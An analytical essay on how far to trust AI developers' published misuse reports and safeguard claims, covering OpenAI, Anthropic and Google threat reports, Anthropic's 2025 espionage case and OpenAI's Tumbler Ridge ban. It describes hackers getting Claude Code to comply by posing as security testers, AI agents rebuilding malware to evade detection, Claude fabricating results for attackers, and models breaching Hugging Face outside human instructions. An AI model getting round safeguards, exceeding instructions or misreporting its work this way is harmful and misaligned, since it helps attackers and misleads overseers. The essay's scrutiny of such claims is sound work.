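# How far to trust AI developers' own accounts of the misuse they stopped and the safeguards that worked

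## What do AI developers publish about misuse they stopped and safeguards that worked?

Companies that build large AI models publish accounts of how people have misused those models and how well their safeguards have worked. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has done so since early 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, publish similar accounts. Outsiders have few other sources, because the companies hold the conversations, the account records and the results of tests on unreleased models. The companies also decide which cases and results to make public.

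Even when everything a company publishes is true, its choice of what to publish affects what readers can reasonably conclude, sometimes more than the facts of any one case do. This selection causes most of the difficulty in judging these accounts.

### The main kinds of account

A *threat report* is a developer's published account of people who misused its models and what it did about them. Most consist of case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has seven. Two are about scams very likely run from Cambodia, one is about a probable Chinese attempt to approach American officials through a fake consulting firm, and four are about covert influence operations, which use fake accounts or fake news outlets to sway opinion.

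Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven "harm areas", including cyber operations, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. It opens with a Russian espionage group that used Claude to monitor whether security products had detected its malware. When a product detected the malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer did. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

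Google's reports draw on a wider range of evidence, because Google also runs a large security business. The November 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, covers misuse of both Gemini and tools that Google doesn't make. Its main example is a hacking system called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on an exposed server. According to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), the system reads software updates, works out which weakness each one fixes, and writes an attack for machines that don't have the update yet.

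Some developers also publish running counts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found in late 2025 that Anthropic maintains a web page with the number of accounts it has banned, appeals it has processed, reports it has made of child sexual abuse material, and requests it has received from law enforcement. Unlike case studies, such counts include routine cases as well as striking ones, but they don't describe what the banned users did.

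The institute found no misuse reports about frontier models from Meta or from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Chinese developers must report misuse to the authorities, which is different from telling the public. So a company's lack of published reports is weak evidence that its models are misused less.

Developers also publish *safeguard claims*, statements that a protective measure works. Most of these appear in the long documents that accompany a new model, often called "system cards". A typical entry gives the share of harmful requests that the model refused in the company's own tests. How much such a test proves depends on who attacked the model, how hard they tried and what counted as success.

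Threat reports also include claims about safeguards. Anthropic writes that in its cyber cases it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and adds that Mythos has safeguards that "greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks". The safeguards may have kept attackers out, but Anthropic would also have found no such activity if attackers got what they needed from weaker models or misused the stronger ones without anyone noticing.

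### One case, from lead to publication

The shortest of OpenAI's influence cases runs to three pages, and a surprising amount of deciding went into them. OpenAI calls it "No Bell".

The case began with a lead from Meta, the owner of Facebook. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing to disclose this, because the disclosure means the case can't count as evidence that OpenAI's own monitoring works. OpenAI didn't say what the lead contained, when it arrived, or whether anyone at OpenAI had already noticed the account.

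Investigators then found that the user was producing articles and social media posts about African politics, mostly favourable to Russia and hostile to Ukraine, Britain and the United States. The user sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions attributed to a manager. OpenAI matched some of this output to Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in several African countries. It also found articles on real African news sites under the byline of a Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. Searches of the university's library and Norway's national research repository found nobody of that name.

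OpenAI links to the searches and to a list of 53 articles here. It kept the conversations private, as one would expect, so readers have to take the match between the user's prompts and the published articles mostly on trust. The same goes for the judgement that the account "likely originated in Russia". OpenAI mentions the Russian instructions and says that some of the Facebook Pages listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine, but it doesn't explain how it reached that judgement.

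OpenAI banned the account but doesn't say when, so readers can't tell how long the user continued after Meta's tip. It also doesn't say whether the user came back under another name. The user had been experimenting with Gemini too, so losing access to ChatGPT may have made little difference.

OpenAI then rated No Bell on the Breakout Scale, a public six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. It put the operation at the low end of category 4, "breakout to mainstream media", because news sites had run its articles. The operation had hardly any reach on social media, where one Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. OpenAI did the scoring itself, and the score affects how important its catch looks.

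OpenAI chose the name No Bell as a pun on an article arguing that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The same user also produced a good deal of drier material on arms exports and on court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. OpenAI included No Bell among its seven cases without explaining why it chose this one or how many other operations it had stopped.

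AI developers use *disruption* to mean the action they say they took against misuse, usually banning accounts. The word doesn't by itself mean that anyone prevented harm. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the activity in every case it describes, but the Russian group had already taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency before Anthropic acted.

OpenAI's longest case makes the same point about refusals. In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the same user, whose account was evidently still open, asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The safeguard had worked and the campaign had gone ahead anyway, apparently without ChatGPT. (It flopped.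 The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views. But that was hardly the refusal's doing.)

### What the threat reports disclose

The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic reports with the May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which is from the same series as the November edition. *Indicators of compromise* are technical traces of an attack, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own systems.

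| | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Google, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | None stated | December 2025 to August 2026 | Since Google's February 2026 report |
| Number of cases | Seven | No count in the introduction; seven harm areas | No count; six themes |
| Stated rule for choosing cases | None | "Most notable and novel" | None |
| Totals | None for accounts banned or operations found | None in the introduction | None for accounts disabled |
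| Technical traces | A few website names and hashtags | Malware names, some web domains, and a heading for indicators of compromise under the first case | Names of malware and tools, tables of attack techniques; no attackers' addresses or file fingerprints |

The companies' disclosure is weakest on totals. All three give detailed figures within individual cases. Anthropic reports that one criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for passwords, and OpenAI gives the rupiah amount on a scammer's fake invoice. But none of the companies indicates how many other cases there were. Matthews also noted that Google's November edition didn't disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked.

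Even the reporting periods are inconsistent. The introduction to Anthropic's report refers to the past eight months, but its section on cyber operations first refers to the past six, then dates the cases from December through August. This is probably careless editing, and it matters mainly to readers who want to calculate a rate, because they need to know how many months to divide by.

### Why "not typical" matters

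Anthropic is the only one of the three to state a rule for choosing its cases. It acknowledges that they "aren't typical misuse" but examples of "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has identified. This is *selective reporting*, which means choosing what to publish based on how the results turned out. It needn't be dishonest, since a company that aims to warn others about new tricks has no reason to report old ones.

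As a result, nobody can use the published cases to estimate what misuse looks like in general. Such an estimate needs a *denominator*, the total from which the reported cases come, such as all the misuse a company detected or all the tests it ran. Suppose a developer stops 1,000 operations in a year, and AI agents did most of the work in 20 of them. If the developer publishes the 30 most novel operations and those include all 20, AI agents did most of the work in two thirds of the published cases, but in only 2 percent of all the operations the developer stopped.

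Anthropic reports a trend toward autonomous attacks: in most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself instead of merely answering an attacker's questions. Since autonomy is a large part of what made these cases novel, we would expect a selection of novel cases to be mostly autonomous whether such attacks are common or rare. Anthropic also writes that an attack method it documented in November 2025, in its account of a suspected state espionage campaign, has since spread to every class of actor it investigated. That could be true even if it found only one case per class.

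Google's May edition reports that malicious actors, like everyone else, use language models most often for research and troubleshooting. Such remarks about typical use are rare. Google gives no figure, but the remark suggests that a typical case might look quite different from the ones that fill threat reports.

A true case study shows that something happened at least once. Defenders who learn of a single confirmed instance of AI agents rebuilding malware to escape detection can prepare for it without knowing how often it occurs. But a case study doesn't support a comparison between companies, since a developer with more alarming cases may just have better investigators or a lower bar for publication. It also doesn't show that the company catches most misuse.

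For that last question the relevant quantity is the *detection rate*, the share of all actual misuse that the developer notices:

detection rate = misuse detected ÷ all misuse that took place

Nobody can calculate the fraction of misuse a developer caught, because undetected misuse is missing from the records and the total is therefore unknown. Counts of banned accounts have the same problem. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts in one half-year and 2,000 in the next. Misuse may have doubled while the developer kept catching a tenth of it, or misuse may have stayed level while the developer went from catching a tenth to catching a fifth. The same counts are consistent with a worsening problem or with better detection.

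### Why developers publish, and why they might not

The companies give public-spirited reasons for publishing. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which announced its February report, OpenAI hoped that industry and society would be "better placed to identify and avoid such threats". Anthropic cites "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services" and hopes to help other developers spot the same patterns on their own platforms. Google says its reports are a way to share findings and countermeasures with the security and AI community. There's no good reason to think these motives are fake, and No Bell began with one company passing information to another.

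Developers may also have a commercial motive for publishing these cases. When Anthropic reports that it caught spies using Claude to rewrite malware faster than security products can catch it, potential customers can infer that Claude writes software well and that Anthropic watches for misuse. A dramatic case like this works as advertising whether or not anyone intended it to.

Google's interest is easier to see because it sells defenses against the attacks it reports. The summary attached to Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), the post that accompanied the November edition, promises to show how attackers are changing and how the company's product, Google AI Threat Defense, uses Gemini to stop them. The threat report itself has a link above the text for booking a product demonstration. In The Hill, Mancini's *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (2026)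 quotes the threat group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, warning that defenders must "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind.

Hultquist also played down the threat, saying that most attackers weren't using groundbreaking methods and were still going after known weaknesses, only faster. Google acknowledged that the autonomous tools often leave recognisable traces and that some of their attacks fail. A company interested only in frightening customers would have left that out. Google's commercial interest is a reason to look harder at the framing and the choice of cases, but a much weaker reason to suspect that it invented exploit_agent.

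Developers also have reasons to stay silent. In every case study, a company admits that its model helped someone do something bad, and victims and prosecutors can read it. Mancini reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its models, acting outside human instructions, breached the start-up Hugging Face in July 2026. The complaint accused the company of failing to be open with the public, among other things, and OpenAI responded by pointing to the technical report it had published on the incident. Nobody had misused the models in that case, but a published account of misuse can likewise supply facts to plaintiffs and help the company defend itself.

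Publishing details of misuse can also help copycats. Google's May edition names the tools that attackers use to pool accounts and avoid bans, which is useful to security teams but could also help fraudsters. Companies have sound reasons to withhold some details, but readers can't tell from a report whether details were left out to protect the public or the company.

These pressures probably favour cases in which the perpetrator was impressive, the company noticed in time and the outcome is clear. A company has more to lose and less to gain from publishing a case it missed for months. OpenAI's February report does include a tip from outside and a refusal that changed nothing, so the bias isn't absolute.

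### Claims that someone could check

A *checkable claim* is one that a company states precisely enough, and with enough accessible evidence, that an independent person could show it to be false if it were. A single case study often includes some claims that meet both conditions and others that meet neither.

Anyone with a browser can check that Dr Godsin doesn't exist by repeating the searches. OpenAI also says it banned an account, but only OpenAI can see whether that's true. In another case, OpenAI reports that a user generated seven tweets from one prompt and that six of them appeared on different X accounts, with views ranging from 57 to over 150,000. OpenAI concludes that an account's following mattered more than the use of AI. Outsiders could look up the tweets and view counts as long as the posts stay online, but they can't see the prompt, and the argument depends on all the tweets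 having come from the same one.

One example in Google's May edition falls short on both counts. Google found criminals planning a mass attack through a previously unknown software flaw, and believes that an AI model helped them find and exploit it. Part of the evidence is the style of the attackers' code, which was full of textbook explanations and included a made-up severity score. Google doesn't name the vulnerable software, so outsiders can't easily examine the flaw. It also writes that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, which is an honest hedge but one that no future event could contradict.

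Indicators of compromise are the closest these reports come to a public test, since any organisation can search its own logs for a listed address. A match is good evidence that the attackers were there, but it doesn't show whether Claude was doing the work for them. Anthropic has the best records for settling that question.

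## Could outsiders verify Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report?

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught Chinese state hackers using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Outsiders could check very little of the account at the time, and what Anthropic has published since doesn't let them check much more. Much of the account is probably true anyway.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a 13-page report on a group the company named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them. The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software by itself, and got it to comply by posing as security testers. Anthropic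 estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical operations", and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without people. The company banned the accounts involved.

Anthropic's report makes five claims: that the campaign happened, that the Chinese state was behind it, that Claude did most of the work, that the campaign was unprecedented, and that Anthropic stopped it. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

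### Did the campaign happen?

The only public evidence in November 2025 was Anthropic's own account. The company didn't name the victims, publish the prompts, or name the hacking tools, even though most of the tools were open-source programs that anyone can download.

Security researchers complained most about the report's lack of indicators of compromise. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without them defenders couldn't tell whether they were victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote in a post quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

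Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. In December 2025 Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath that the recipients included other leading AI labs. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

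Klein's reply reasonably answers the worry that nobody could defend themselves, at least for organisations that received the information. It does much less to help outsiders verify the report. Some recipients could presumably check Anthropic's claims, but none seems to have published what it found, and a company that searched its logs and found nothing would have had little reason to announce it.

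Publishing the indicators might not have helped outsiders verify much either. Legitimate security testers use the same open-source tools, so file fingerprints would have matched plenty of innocent activity. The attackers' network addresses would have been more useful, although Graham testified that the group hid behind an "obfuscated network" that it controlled. A victim with good logs from September 2025 could still have compared addresses and times to confirm an intrusion, but not Claude's part in it.

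The number of successful break-ins is also hard to verify. Claude often overstated its findings to the hackers and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. So Claude's reports of success in Anthropic's records don't prove that anyone got in. Anthropic wrote that its investigation "validated" a handful of intrusions, which suggests that it saw this problem, but it didn't explain how. The victims would know best, but outsiders can't ask them because Anthropic didn't name them.

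This also means that no outsider could prove the claim false. If Anthropic had named a chemical company, that company could have denied the claim. The best reason to believe the campaign happened is that Anthropic says it told victims, authorities and rival labs about it, and a false story would have been hard to maintain with so many people involved.

No government, victim or security firm appears to have published its own evidence since. Some later documents rely on Anthropic's report, though readers might mistake them for independent confirmation. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, lists more than 20 techniques in its entry on the campaign and cites only Anthropic's report for them. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) also relies on that report when it says the case "settled a question that had been theoretical".

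### Was it the Chinese state?

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence" but gave no reasons in the report. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said he wasn't familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence". The ministry could be expected to say that whether or not China was responsible, but it was a fair description of what Anthropic had published.

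Anthropic's reasons for attributing the campaign to Chinese state hackers came out later, in interviews and testimony. Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that fit the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked roughly nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't discuss.

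The infrastructure overlap is potentially the strongest of these and also the one outsiders can't examine. The working day is vivid but weaker, since several countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor can keep office hours. A holiday narrows the field more, but neither man named it, and with a date anyone with a calendar could have tested the point. (The obvious candidate, National Day, falls on 1 October, which is late for a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September and spent about ten days shutting down.)

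Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely watched American model when they could build something in-house. She suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice, not that Anthropic had the wrong country. But if noisy and stealthy behaviour both count as signs of the Chinese state, behaviour is a weak test of the attribution. A contrary finding from a government or security firm that held the private indicators would have been strong evidence against it, and none has surfaced.

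### How much of the work did Claude do?

The report's most quoted figure, 80 to 90 percent, is also the hardest to check. Anthropic wrote that an analysis of tempo, request volumes and activity patterns "confirms" the figure, but it didn't publish the analysis. It's also unclear what the figure is a percentage of. The report's summary describes it as the share of "tactical operations" that Claude executed, while Anthropic's accompanying blog post describes it as the share of "the campaign". Graham told Congress it was the share of work "that previously required humans to do".

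The choice matters because people had to build the system before Claude could do anything. The hackers wrote a software framework that divided each attack into small tasks, passed them to Claude, tracked progress and connected Claude to the hacking tools. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was "the hardest part of this entire system" and the part that took intensive human work.

If Claude did the equivalent of 900 hours of work during the attacks and people spent 100 hours supervising it, Claude's share of that work would be 90 percent. If people had also spent 800 hours building the framework, Claude's share of the whole campaign would be 50 percent. Anthropic hasn't said how long the framework took to build.

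The figure doesn't seem to measure time either. In one example from the report, Claude works for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes, which would put Claude's share of the time between 86 and 99 percent. Anthropic was presumably counting tasks, in which case the result would depend on how it divided the work into tasks.

Anthropic's main public argument that Claude had acted autonomously was the speed of the requests. The blog post originally described "thousands of requests per second". A day later Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", roughly a thousandfold reduction, and noted the error at the foot of the page. It deserves credit for correcting the mistake quickly and openly. The corrected rate is still too fast for someone typing, so it's good evidence that software was sending the requests, but much weaker evidence of how many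 of the decisions Claude made.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know "which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which standard tools could have handled. She also wanted to know where Claude had made things up and how often people had to step in. Anthropic had partly answered the last question. It estimated that people stepped in for perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it. But the hackers also had to check Claude's unreliable results, and outsiders don't know how much work that took.

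Klein described the operation differently to two news outlets. He said the attacks happened "literally with the click of a button" in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again*. He also mentioned the click to CyberScoop, but added that people had done a lot of engineering beforehand and reviewed Claude's results afterwards. He said Anthropic hadn't called the operation fully automatic because it still needed a human operator. The two accounts are consistent, but the first alone gives a very different impression of the attack.

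Victims couldn't have settled this question even if they had come forward. Their logs might record which commands ran on their machines, but not whether a person or a model wrote them. Only Anthropic and the hackers have the conversations. An independent reviewer with access to them could count how many decisions came from the hackers and how many from the model, and could find that the figure was wrong. Anthropic hasn't announced any such review.

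### Was it the first?

In principle this is the easiest of the five claims to refute, because one earlier example would be enough. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed to two candidates from the previous month. The security firm Volexity had reported that a group it believed to be linked to China was using language models in its operations, and OpenAI had reported that hackers were using its models to write basic malware.

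Neither is a real counterexample, because in both cases AI assisted people who were running the attack. Anthropic made a narrower claim, to the first *documented* *large-scale* attack carried out *without substantial human intervention*. Each added condition makes it easier to be first. The last condition also depends on the autonomy estimate, so anyone who doubts that Claude did most of the work can't tell whether the campaign qualifies.

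Volexity's report shows what outsiders can do without access to the AI company's records. Volexity published technical indicators and inferred the use of AI from the attackers' pace, the variety of their campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. It acknowledged that no single piece of data could prove AI was used. Its conclusion was more modest than Anthropic's, but other people could examine the evidence for it.

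Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does gain if people think powerful AI needs careful handling by companies like Anthropic. Meta had released open models, so LeCun wasn't neutral either. His accusation doesn't help establish whether 30 organisations came under attack.

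### Did Anthropic stop it?

Anthropic banned the accounts, and there's no particular reason to doubt that. Graham testified that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. By then the hackers had broken into several organisations and taken data.

Banning the accounts also wouldn't have removed the hackers from the victims' networks. In one example from the report, Claude creates a hidden account that would let the attackers return to a victim's system. Anthropic wrote that the group had apparently handed its access to other teams for longer operations, and those teams may not have needed Claude. The company can show from its own records that it cut the group off from these accounts, but only the victims and perhaps the authorities could confirm whether the spying stopped.

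Anthropic says it coordinated with authorities, but the hearing did little to confirm this. Representative Josh Brecheen wanted to thank whichever part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with the company, and Graham couldn't name one. When another member asked what the department and CISA could see of such incidents, Graham wasn't familiar with the details. He heads a research team, not the team that investigated the case, so his answers are hardly evidence that the coordination never took place. Members spent much of the session on chip exports, immigration and electricity for data centres, and the public record still lacks a government account of what Anthropic passed on and when.

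### How the claims changed in retelling

Anthropic distinguished between targets and successful intrusions, but some news coverage did not. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that Anthropic had claimed the group used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations". The headline of The Record's article, *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks*, could easily give the same impression, although the text correctly separates about 30 targets from several breaches.

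Anthropic's hedges also got lost in news coverage. The company had written that it *believed* this was the first documented case, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) dropped the qualifier and called it "the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack". Journalists aren't entirely to blame. In its own summary, Anthropic hedged one "first", but in the next sentence it stated as fact that this was the first time an AI agent had got into confirmed high-value targets.

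Accounts of where the victims were also changed. Graham's written testimony referred to "foreign governments and global companies". At the same hearing, another witness, the investor Michael Coates, wrote of targets "across the United States", and Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country" while arguing against selling advanced chips to China. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's article about the hearing, then referred to "approximately 30 US targets". Some of the global companies may well have been American, but nothing Anthropic published indicates that all 30 targets were.

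Retelling didn't always make the story more dramatic. When the Republican majority of the House Committee on Homeland Security invited Anthropic to testify, it described the operation as "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025), which is arguably a better summary than Anthropic's own title.

### The better-documented case of September 2026

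Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers cases chosen for being notable and novel, answers some of the 2025 criticism, including Beaumont's complaint. It names malware, and several of its cases have sections for technical indicators such as attackers' network addresses, Telegram groups and the places where stolen data went.

The Russian espionage case also overlaps with a campaign that other organisations had already described. Hackers had taken control of guest Wi-Fi systems at hotels and conference centres and used them to send travellers to fake Microsoft sign-in pages or to malware disguised as a software update. The security firm ReliaQuest reported on this on 23 July 2026. Four days later ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, passed on a warning in *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026). On 31 July Microsoft (2026) published a long technical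 account of the campaign, which it called CaptiveCrunch. The account included four web domains, six network addresses, two file fingerprints, and ready-made searches that Microsoft's customers could run on their own systems.

Anthropic linked its Russian case to that account. Some of its claims gain a lot from the link and others gain nothing.

| Anthropic's claim about the Russian group | What Microsoft published |
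|---|---|
| It hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware | The same method, with indicators that others can check |
| It is linked to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group | The same attribution, from a comparison with the group's earlier operations |
| It used AI at every stage | AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations, with little detail |
| Its AI agents rebuilt malware that security products had detected | The hackers were "rapidly iterating" on their malware; nothing on whether AI agents did it |
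| It stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African agency | Nothing |
| Anthropic disrupted the activity | Nothing on Anthropic's action; the intrusions were "ongoing" on 31 July |

The two companies are very likely describing the same toolkit. They mostly use different names for the malware, but Anthropic lists a program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found one that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service". Both also describe tools that block security updates on a victim's computer. Names that bland could match by coincidence, but that's much less likely when both companies also describe the same hotel trick in the same months.

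So outsiders now have good evidence that this campaign took place, but weaker evidence that AI supported much of it. Microsoft said that AI did, but it also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its statement may depend partly on what they told it. To the extent that it does, treating the statement as independent confirmation counts Anthropic's evidence twice. From its own analysis, Microsoft showed a malicious script full of tidy comments explaining each step, and concluded only that the author "might" have had AI help.

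Attribution is difficult even when indicators are published. Microsoft attributed CaptiveCrunch to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. According to CPO Magazine, ReliaQuest had linked similar hotel attacks to a group run by Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Microsoft acknowledged that the methods resembled those of the GRU group. Because the two companies linked similar attacks to different agencies, publishing the indicators for GTG-1002 in November 2025 probably wouldn't have settled who was behind it.

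Anthropic also became more precise about autonomy. Instead of relying on one percentage, it distinguished between people who asked Claude for help with code, people who had Claude run an attack but picked each target themselves, and operations that ran for hours or days with little supervision. These categories are more informative than "80 to 90 percent", but readers still need Anthropic's records to check which one a case belongs in. The confusion between targets and victims also continued. Anthropic had counted more than 20 organisations in the Russian group's "operational planning, reconnaissance, and live operations", but CyberScoop reported in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the campaign "hit" more than 20.

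The new report adds almost no evidence about the 2025 case. Anthropic mentions the earlier campaign as the source of methods that have since spread, and now calls it "suspected" state-sponsored. Anthropic uses "suspected" for state groups throughout the new report, so the word is more likely to be house style than a quiet retreat from "high confidence". The Russian case does show that Anthropic's investigators can find a real espionage campaign, which makes it somewhat more believable that they found one in 2025, but it doesn't show who was behind GTG-1002 or how much of the work Claude did.

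## Which cases never reach the published accounts?

Outsiders can argue about GTG-1002 because Anthropic disclosed it, but they never hear about some other cases. Sometimes the developer doesn't notice the misuse, and sometimes it notices and acts but tells nobody, much as drug companies have left trials unpublished. Developers also sometimes publish a case without its bad outcome, either because they omitted it or because they never learned of it.

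Suppose people use a model for 1,000 harmful operations in a year. The developer detects 300, publishes 10, and knows what happened to the victims in 2 of those 10. Readers then see 1 percent of the operations and learn what happened to the victims in 0.2 percent. Better monitoring would increase the number detected, but readers would see more cases only if the developer decided to publish more.

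Developers often can't learn the outcome of misuse. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a fake dating agency that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It warned that its main source was what the scammers had typed, none of which it could verify.

One case in Canada involved all of these losses.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, injured about 25 other people, and killed herself.

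OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier, in June 2025. Its fullest explanation is a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI didn't tell the police, because from what it could see at the time it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

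OpenAI staff apparently found it hard to decide whether to alert the authorities. About a dozen employees debated it, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The user then opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed her. According to O'Leary, OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police.

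The public learned of the ban ten days after the killings, when the Journal first reported it. Other outlets followed, including Bloomberg Law with *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). By then OpenAI had contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police on its own initiative, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

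Victims' families, survivors and the province are now suing. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty complaints from September. They allege, in claims no court has tested, that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat of gun violence and recommended calling the police, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that department was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. The statement Bond quoted doesn't address whether investigators recommended the call.

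The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history would show how credible the threat looked in June 2025. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes British Columbia's attorney general as saying that the province asked OpenAI for the conversations and the company refused.

OpenAI published its February threat report on 25 February, the day before O'Leary's letter, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). None of the report's seven cases concerned a violent user. Threat reports mostly deal with organised groups, and OpenAI could hardly have turned an open police investigation into a case study within two weeks. Still, someone relying on the report to learn how people misuse ChatGPT wouldn't have known that cases like this one existed.

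### How the case would look in a count of bans

If OpenAI had published a count of accounts banned for violence at the end of 2025, this case would have added one to it. The case would have looked like a success, because an automated system had flagged a dangerous user, people had reviewed the account, and OpenAI had closed it.

The second account wouldn't have appeared in a count of bans, because OpenAI hadn't banned it. The count is the same whether a user gives up after losing an account or opens another one undetected and goes on to kill eight people. If OpenAI had found and closed the second account too, the total would have gone up by one, and the same person would have counted as two successes.

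The ban may even have left OpenAI knowing less about this user, because she moved from an account its reviewers had read to one they hadn't.

For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives the number of government requests for user data and the number of reports about child sexual exploitation (126,597), but no figure for bans or for violent users referred to the police. Most bans wouldn't become public in any other way either. In an April 2026 post, *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI explains that most enforcement, "including bans for violence", happens directly between the company and the user.

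### OpenAI's reasons, and what it changed

OpenAI's main reason for not calling the police was that the case didn't meet its threshold, which required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It also cited privacy. Both reasons are respectable. People ask ChatGPT about violence because they're writing novels, following the news or having a terrible week, and reporting all of them would send police to many harmless people.

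But O'Leary's letter also shows how much referral depended on where OpenAI set its threshold. She wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. Under the new rules, she said, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

She also wrote that OpenAI had been changing its referral rules "over the past several months", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the shooting, though she didn't give more precise dates. OpenAI says this account would have met the looser criteria. If they were already in force by January, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had previously banned for violence, but nothing in the letter suggests that it did.

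OpenAI promised the Canadian government a direct line to the country's police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police.

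Lower thresholds also give reviewers more flagged conversations to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" of reviewers who couldn't keep up. The developer has only technically detected misuse if software flags a conversation but nobody reads it in time.

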